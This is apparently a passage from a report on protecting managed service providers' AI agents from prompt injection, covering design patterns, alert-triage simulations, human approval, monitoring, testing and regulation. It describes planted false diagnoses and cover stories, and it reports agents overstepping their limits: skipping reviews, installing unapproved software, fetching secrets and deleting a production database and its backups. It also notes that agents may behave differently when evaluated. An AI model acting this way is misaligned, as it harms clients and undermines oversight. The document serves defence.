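The patterns suit some MSP tasks better than others. Map-reduce works well for sorting tickets, because a malicious ticket can only affect its own category. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the similar example of an invoice search, in which a malicious file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice. Map-reduce is less useful in alert triage, where an intruder succeeds if their own alert is labelled harmless. The pattern would stop that alert from affecting the verdicts on other alerts, but it wouldn't prevent the false verdict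 on the alert itself.

Plan-then-execute also relies on the request being trustworthy. That is reasonable when a technician types the request, but when an emailed ticket starts the agent, an outsider wrote it. The provider could instead give the agent a fixed task, such as diagnosing the device registered to the sender, and treat the email only as data.

The best-known implementation of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A model that sees only the user's request writes a program to fulfil it. A conventional software interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. For example, it can block the program from sending a confidential file to an address found in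 an untrusted document.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for office work, but AgentDojo doesn't include fault diagnosis. The guarantees cover actions and the flow of data but not whether a text is true, so a summary that CaMeL produces from a poisoned log could still contain the attacker's false diagnosis.

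According to the SC Media article, CaMeL has no production-grade version, and none of the mainstream agent programs, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, has adopted it or the dual-model pattern.

The November survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related system for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrowly defined permissions and isolation. In the system's evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. This is useful because an agent that gives up halfway can leave a server broken, but it isn't evidence that the system resists planted text.

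### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a provider can apply to a product without rebuilding it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes to a system, which matter to an MSP as much as leaks do.

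Microsoft's alert triage agent appears to have all three properties when it handles a reported phishing email, because it reads the email, can access security data and can close the alert by itself. Under the rule, a person or a separate check would have to confirm at least some of these closures. Atera's Robin also has all three when it reads an employee's message and then changes an account.

An agent may switch between permitted combinations during its work. For example, it can search the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. An MSP could let one session read a ticket and return a category, not a free-text summary. A new session that sees only that category could then make changes.

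Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't prevent some less serious consequences, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For an MSP, a false diagnosis can be serious, because a technician may act on it. Meta also expects difficulty with background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Overnight alert handling is such a process, and providers buy agents for it partly so that staff don't have to work at night.

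### Whether fault diagnosis fits a fixed plan

The AIOpsDoom paper argues that defences of this kind, based on policies or expected behaviour, don't transfer easily to open-ended operations tasks with many stages, such as finding the cause of an outage. An assistant that sends a schedule can list its tool calls in advance, but an agent that diagnoses a fault learns from each result where to look next and can't know the right fix until it has found the cause.

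The objection is convincing when the agent is making a fix, but weaker when it is investigating. In the researchers' step-by-step example, the agent listed the available metrics, read three of them, and then fetched a web server log and the traces. All six steps only read data. A provider doesn't have to predict the order of such steps, because it can permit any read within one client's systems and forbid changes until the investigation is over.

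Diagnosis can also be divided into fixed stages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment that split root-cause analysis into four logged stages. When a diagnosis failed, the developers could identify the stage responsible and rerun the process from there with a correction. The experiment was about finding errors, not resisting attackers, but developers could also grant or remove an agent's permissions between stages.

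For the fix, the provider can prepare a short program that covers common faults:

```
log = read_log("booking-server", "last hour")
cause = reader(log, ["service stopped", "disk full", "other"])

if cause == "service stopped":
    restart_service("booking-server")
elif cause == "disk full":
    run_script("delete temporary files", "booking-server")
else:
    open_ticket("technician")
```

Here, the reader is a language model without tools, and the program accepts only the three listed answers. The attacker's text about an outdated web server can't make the program install anything, because the program has no installation step. At worst, the text can cause an unnecessary restart or clean-up. If the reader answers "other", a technician investigates.

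This program is less strict than the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, because untrusted text still influences which repair runs. An attacker could, for example, trigger restarts during opening hours. Bilal and colleagues recommend checking claims in telemetry against independent measurements. Before restarting a service, the program could check the operating system's record of whether the service has stopped, which an outsider can't falsify by typing into a web form. Such a check works for a stopped service or a full disk, but no single measurement can show whether an outdated component is causing the errors.

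So a fixed plan does not work for unfamiliar faults, where an agent with wide permissions would be most useful and most dangerous. Such a plan suits routine faults with a known repair and a measurable cause, and an MSP could automate those first.

### Limiting which alerts a model may close

Canale tested a similar limit for alert triage, using the simulated company from his earlier experiments. Conventional software first gives each person, device or service a risk score. A new signal raises the score according to

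r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

where r is the old score, w is the weight of the signal and r′ is the new score. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight. If a device has a score of 0.7 and another signal with a weight of 0.7 arrives, the new score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The score also falls over time, and part of each signal's weight spreads to connected people and devices.

A fixed policy then determines what the language model may do. It sends rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts. The model receives only the remaining alerts, and it may close one only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. A false explanation in a log field might mislead the model, but it can't lower the risk score, because the model doesn't calculate that score.

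Canale ran this system with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods. They contained 209 attacks, of which the conventional software detected 127. The policy sent 102 of these, or 80%, to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on that verdict, and each still had at least one open alert afterwards. The model also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open. This redundancy came from the spread of risk between connected people and devices. A small client with few log sources would probably produce fewer alerts per attack, so one wrong decision could hide the whole intrusion.

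The model erased none of the 25 original cases, but it erased four attacks on three new worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design. Two of the four were of types that nobody had considered when tuning the rules. Even if the 25 original cases had been independent, zero losses would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level. Canale also let an attacker revise a cover story over four rounds for each of seven attacks. None of them disappeared from the analysts' queue, but the sample is small.

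The 80% figure also covers only detected attacks, and limits on the model cannot help against an attack that never raised an alert. The policy protected 102 cases, about half of all 209 attacks in the simulation. The software detected 113 of the 128 attacks of types for which the rules had been tuned, but only 14 of the 81 attacks of other types.

The choice of model still matters for the alerts that the policy leaves to the model. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small Qwen model after one pass of training, the Qwen model erased 15 of the 25 cases. Its reported confidence was 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it. Providers shouldn't rely on a model's self-reported confidence.

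An MSP can adopt the principle without copying Canale's scoring system. It could list alerts that the model is not allowed to close, such as those for a new administrator account, disabled security software or deleted backups. Each addition gives analysts more work, but no planted text can remove those alerts from their queue.

### The limits of human approval

Human approval is slow and expensive, but it is the most flexible of these controls because a person can recognise a harmful action that no rule covers.

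In Canale's simulation, automatic containment was about three times as fast as human review of every alert, but it stopped only 17 attacks, while human review stopped 32. The model acted on its own when it was at least 80% confident that an alert was malicious. The median times include only the attacks that each method contained, so the faster time doesn't make up for the attacks that the model missed. Ransomware can encrypt many machines within minutes, so a provider might still let the model respond to some attacks automatically and have people handle the rest.

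The model also acted against harmless activity, such as an engineer's urgent repair, in 2 of its 16 daily actions. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 wrong actions out of 14. If the model isolated the dental practice's server by mistake, the receptionist would be unable to use the appointment book until someone reversed the action. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect few systems.

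Reviewing everything is hardly realistic for an MSP. If each review took ten minutes, the simulation's 76 reviews a day would take almost 13 hours for one company with 200 employees. A real company would see far fewer attacks than the simulation, but an MSP has many clients.

People who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may blindly confirm warnings. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures how often this happens to technicians who supervise AI agents. Canale's simulation includes a realistic delay for human review, but not the errors a reviewer might make by the seventieth alert. The figure of 32 contained attacks may therefore overstate how well human review works.

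Technicians find it harder to read approval requests carefully when attacks are rare. Suppose a technician receives 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is malicious. A malicious request then arrives about once every 20 working days. By then the technician has correctly approved roughly a thousand harmless requests and has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

A provider can reduce the number of approval requests by using rules for the clear cases. Reads and easily reversible repairs can run without approval, and the rule engine can reject forbidden commands automatically. People then review only changes that are hard to undo or affect many machines. Having fewer requests also makes it practical to require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as running a script at every client.

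Another AI system could review the requests instead. ConnectWise already sells an agent that monitors other agents, and Meta is researching whether such agents could provide the supervision its rule requires. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but if it reads the same log as the first agent, the same false diagnosis may mislead it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing how data led to an action, as CaMeL does, may make human approval more efficient. In the booking page example, the software could show the reviewer that the address of the proposed software source came from a field that a website visitor had filled in. This information has to come from software that tracks the data, because an agent that has accepted the attacker's explanation may omit where the address came from in its summary.

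## Testing, monitoring and responsibility in daily operation

An agent can become riskier after the provider approves it. The vendor may replace the model, a technician may connect another tool, or a permission from a trial may stay in place. The provider therefore has to track its agents, test them repeatedly and be able to stop them at every client.

Two sets of recommendations cover this work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. Huntress, a company that sells security monitoring to MSPs, publishes a checklist called *AI Security Best Practices for MSPs*. Neither document reports any tests of its recommendations.

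### An inventory of agents and their access

Huntress advises MSPs to start with an inventory. For each agent, the provider records the vendor, version, purpose, owner, login method, permissions, data and connected tools. The provider then compares this list with the software on client machines, the applications approved in each cloud tenant, and the login records. A staff survey would probably have missed the forgotten RMM+ extensions that attackers used in November.

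The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and recommend denying access to any agent or key that is missing from the registry. A forgotten agent would then stop working, and anyone who still needed it would have to register it. The measure doesn't protect against stolen credentials for a registered agent, as in the Drift thefts.

For an MSP, the most useful entry is the list of client tenants each credential can access, because it shows in advance which clients an incident could affect. Huntress recommends reviewing each agent at least quarterly and whenever its owner, permissions or connections change.

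### Records that link an action to the text behind it

An ordinary log might show that an agent restarted a service at 02:14, but not that the agent had just read a log entry written by a website visitor. The government agencies describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

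A more useful record would also list what the agent had read and who wrote it. For the dental practice, it might look like this:

```
time:         02:14:07
agent:        repair agent, version 3.2
client:       dental practice
action:       restart_service("booking-server")
allowed by:   rule for stopped services
inputs read:  web log lines 8810-8909; ticket 4471
written by:   website visitors; receptionist
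result:       service running
```

This record narrows the search but doesn't prove which passage caused the restart. Check Point's experiment with scripted teammates suggests that the agent's own explanation is unreliable. An investigator can instead rerun the agent in a test environment with and without the suspicious passage. Each version needs several runs, because a model may act differently on the same input.

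The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. In one of their examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The logs also need protection because they contain clients' data.

In *Cyber security*, a November opinion article, Miller describes what his company, HelmGuard, found when it began monitoring its own AI agents. The agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems, although nobody had attacked them. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where someone who read only the final report could easily miss them. Miller does not say how many times they occurred.

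### Limits on speed and spending

Both sets of recommendations include rate limits. A spending limit stops an agent that repeats expensive model calls because of a fault or an attacker trying to exhaust the provider's budget. A limit on the number of machines an agent can change is more important for protecting clients from attacks.

In the November ScreenConnect attack, the intruders reached at least 288 machines in about 90 minutes. If the software had allowed changes to no more than five machines in any hour, they could have reached at most ten in that time. The limit has to apply across all clients, because five machines an hour at each of 60 clients would still allow 300 an hour. The RMM server must enforce the limit, because an attacker with the agent's credentials can bypass one built into the agent.

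Such a limit would also delay an urgent security update for several hundred machines. A technician could temporarily raise the limit for a specific script after getting the second approval that Huntress recommends for any action that could affect several clients.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

The provider also needs a way to stop an agent everywhere without shutting down the RMM system, backups and other tools that clients still need. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that organisations should know which credentials and network connections each agent uses, so they can cut off a single agent.

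Pausing the agent in its vendor's console isn't enough if an attacker has copied its tokens. The provider must also revoke them in each service that accepts them. Using the steps in Huntress's checklist, an MSP could proceed as follows:

1. Pause the agent and preserve its logs, prompts and tool calls.
2. Revoke its sessions, tokens, keys and delegated permissions, then replace every other secret it could read.
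3. Identify the affected clients and search their systems for new accounts, changed mail rules and other ways for the attacker to return.
4. Inform those clients through an agreed contact.
5. Reconnect the agent only after reviewing its code, permissions and connections.

If the attack is still in progress, the provider should revoke access before copying records. Separate identities for 60 clients limit the damage, but the provider then has 60 sets of credentials to revoke, so it should prepare and rehearse a script for this. Huntress suggests measuring how quickly staff can identify the agent, cut off its access and determine which clients it reached.

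Huntress's response steps don't mention an agent's memories or saved repair procedures. An MSP needs to check these too, because a harmful procedure could return when the agent restarts. The government agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can restore one known to work safely.

Restoring clients' data is a separate problem. Business of Tech, a news and commentary site for managed service providers, cites a report that a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups, leaving only a copy about three months old. The site recommends checking that an agent can't alter the backups and that the backups are recent enough to be useful.

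### Testing in a copy of a client environment

A provider can test an agent in a copy of a client's environment, using invented data but the same tools, permissions and instructions the agent has in daily use. The test should plant false diagnoses in logs, cover stories in alerts, and tickets that ask for another client's records. It also needs harmless versions of the same logs and tickets, because some agents in LogJack ran dangerous commands without any attack.

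An MSP should test the agent's recommendations as well as its actions, and repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change. The differences between LogJack's prompts suggest that a small edit to the instructions could remove much of an agent's resistance to attack. Vendors can change a model without telling the MSP, so it also needs to run tests on a schedule.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a free tool for such tests that the company released in May. Microsoft had first used it internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. RAMPART's most developed tests cover indirect prompt injection through documents, emails, tickets and similar data.

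A developer writes each RAMPART test as a short program and connects it to the agent through an adapter. The test sets up a situation, runs the agent, and checks which tools the agent called and what changed. The build system can run all the tests after each code change and block the release if one fails. Developers can also turn a real incident into a permanent test and check a fix against variations of the original attack.

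Because a model's behaviour varies, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold. Microsoft gives the example that an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs, which would be too lenient for an agent that runs scripts as an administrator. Suppose an agent follows a planted command with probability 0.088, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in LogJack. In 20 independent runs, it would meet the 80% threshold about 97% of the time. Even if the provider allowed no failures at all, the agent would still pass with probability

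(1 − 0.088)²⁰ ≈ 0.16

The provider would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That result would apply only to the situation and text tested, not to a better-written attack.

Microsoft hasn't published results on how many attacks RAMPART finds. The framework can generate attack texts, but Microsoft doesn't describe an attacker who revises them after each refusal. A provider therefore needs a separate test in which a person or another model does this. The provider can then add each successful text to the fixed tests. An MSP that buys a finished product may also need the vendor's help to connect RAMPART, because the tests must observe the agent's tool calls.

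The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that the results of current evaluations may change with small differences in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Testing in a realistic copy of the live environment reduces this problem but can't rule it out, so a new version should go to a few clients before the rest.

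### What the recommendations rest on

The government agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, temporary credentials for powerful actions, and a permission check at every request. In one of their scenarios, a support-ticket agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use the old approval to reach account and billing functions.

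Their advice on prompt injection includes filters, input checks and a clear priority order for instructions. They say input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, a cautious claim that fits the test results. Huntress tells MSPs to treat emails, documents and messages as potentially untrusted, though it doesn't use the term prompt injection.

The table compares the main recommendations with evidence from other studies.

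| Recommendation | Government agencies | Huntress | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities with few rights | Yes | Yes, also separate for each client | Agents with shared accounts read other hotels' data |
| Filters for planted text | Yes | Advises validation, without naming filters | Adaptive attackers defeated most filters tested |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Yes | Yes | One simulation favoured human review, but did not model reviewers' errors |
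| A second agent to check tasks | Yes | No | A model caught 18 of 20 texts in a small test without false diagnoses |
| Inventory and regular access reviews | Yes | Yes | No direct test, though incidents show the cost of forgotten access |
| Rehearsed incident response | Yes | Yes | No direct test for agents |

Even without a test, an inventory and a rehearsal are worth doing. Both take little effort, and a provider can't revoke access it doesn't know about.

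The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Running scripts on a domain controller doesn't qualify, so an MSP that followed this advice strictly would have to leave many product features switched off. But the agencies also describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. Huntress sets no general limit on tasks and relies on approval for dangerous actions.

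### Who answers for the agent's action

If an agent installs an attacker's software on the dental practice's server, the practice will normally seek compensation from the MSP first, because it has a contract with the MSP and usually none with the AI vendor. The MSP may try to recover its costs from the vendor, but the vendor's terms may limit how much it can recover. The practice may bear part of the loss if it connected the agent itself or insisted that the agent make repairs without approval. The outcome depends on the contracts and the applicable national law.

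Business of Tech calls the MSP the "operator of record" when an agent uses an identity that the MSP configured or governs. Clients will probably see the MSP this way too, although the phrase is a commentator's and not a legal category. The site predicts that by the end of 2027, after a widely publicised incident, contracts will require an inventory of agents, documented limits on their permissions, and measured recovery targets. The forecast suggests that such clauses are not yet standard.

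A contract can specify which actions the agent may take alone, who approves the others, how quickly the AI vendor must report a breach, and who pays for the investigation. The provider should also ask its insurer whether a policy covers harm from an agent that acted under a valid login. There is little public information on such insurance terms. Business of Tech cites the backup company MSP360 as linking insurers' expectations to backups that attackers can't alter, but that doesn't establish who pays for an agent's mistake.

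The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add legal duties for MSPs, but it was not yet law at the start of December 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 and lost two House of Lords votes on it in October 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

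The Bill would cover medium and large MSPs and is expected to take full effect by 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026). SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform* reports a government estimate that it would cover 500 to 1,000 providers. These could include providers based abroad. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that later regulations would set the detailed security duties. A small provider that serves dental practices might fall outside the law, in which case its contracts would matter more.

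Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) describes a reporting system with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. MSPs would also have to identify and notify affected customers, according to Spreckley's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a communications agency's summary. A provider whose logs don't show which clients an agent reached would struggle to do this in time.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents. According to Miller, the clause would let the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. It is unclear whether the clause would cover an agent that stayed within its permissions but acted on a false log entry. As Miller describes it, the clause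 deals with gathering information and doesn't determine who compensates the client.

The EU's NIS2 Directive already covers MSPs, but member states have to put it into national law. France is about two years late, and the European Commission has taken the country to the EU's Court of Justice, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 de retour en débat à l’Assemblée nationale* (2026).

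The French National Assembly approved the Résilience bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but a joint committee of both chambers still had to consider it. ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that businesses would have to raise an alert within 24 hours of a significant incident, submit a notification within 72 hours and send a final report within a month. For the most important organisations, fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill also makes supply-chain security an explicit duty and holds management responsible for supervising it. A client covered by the law would therefore have to examine its MSP's security rather than leave the matter entirely to the provider.

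The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to TechRadar, they must assess and reduce risks, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The developer of the model behind an MSP's agent may be a different company from the vendor that built the agent and chose its tools.
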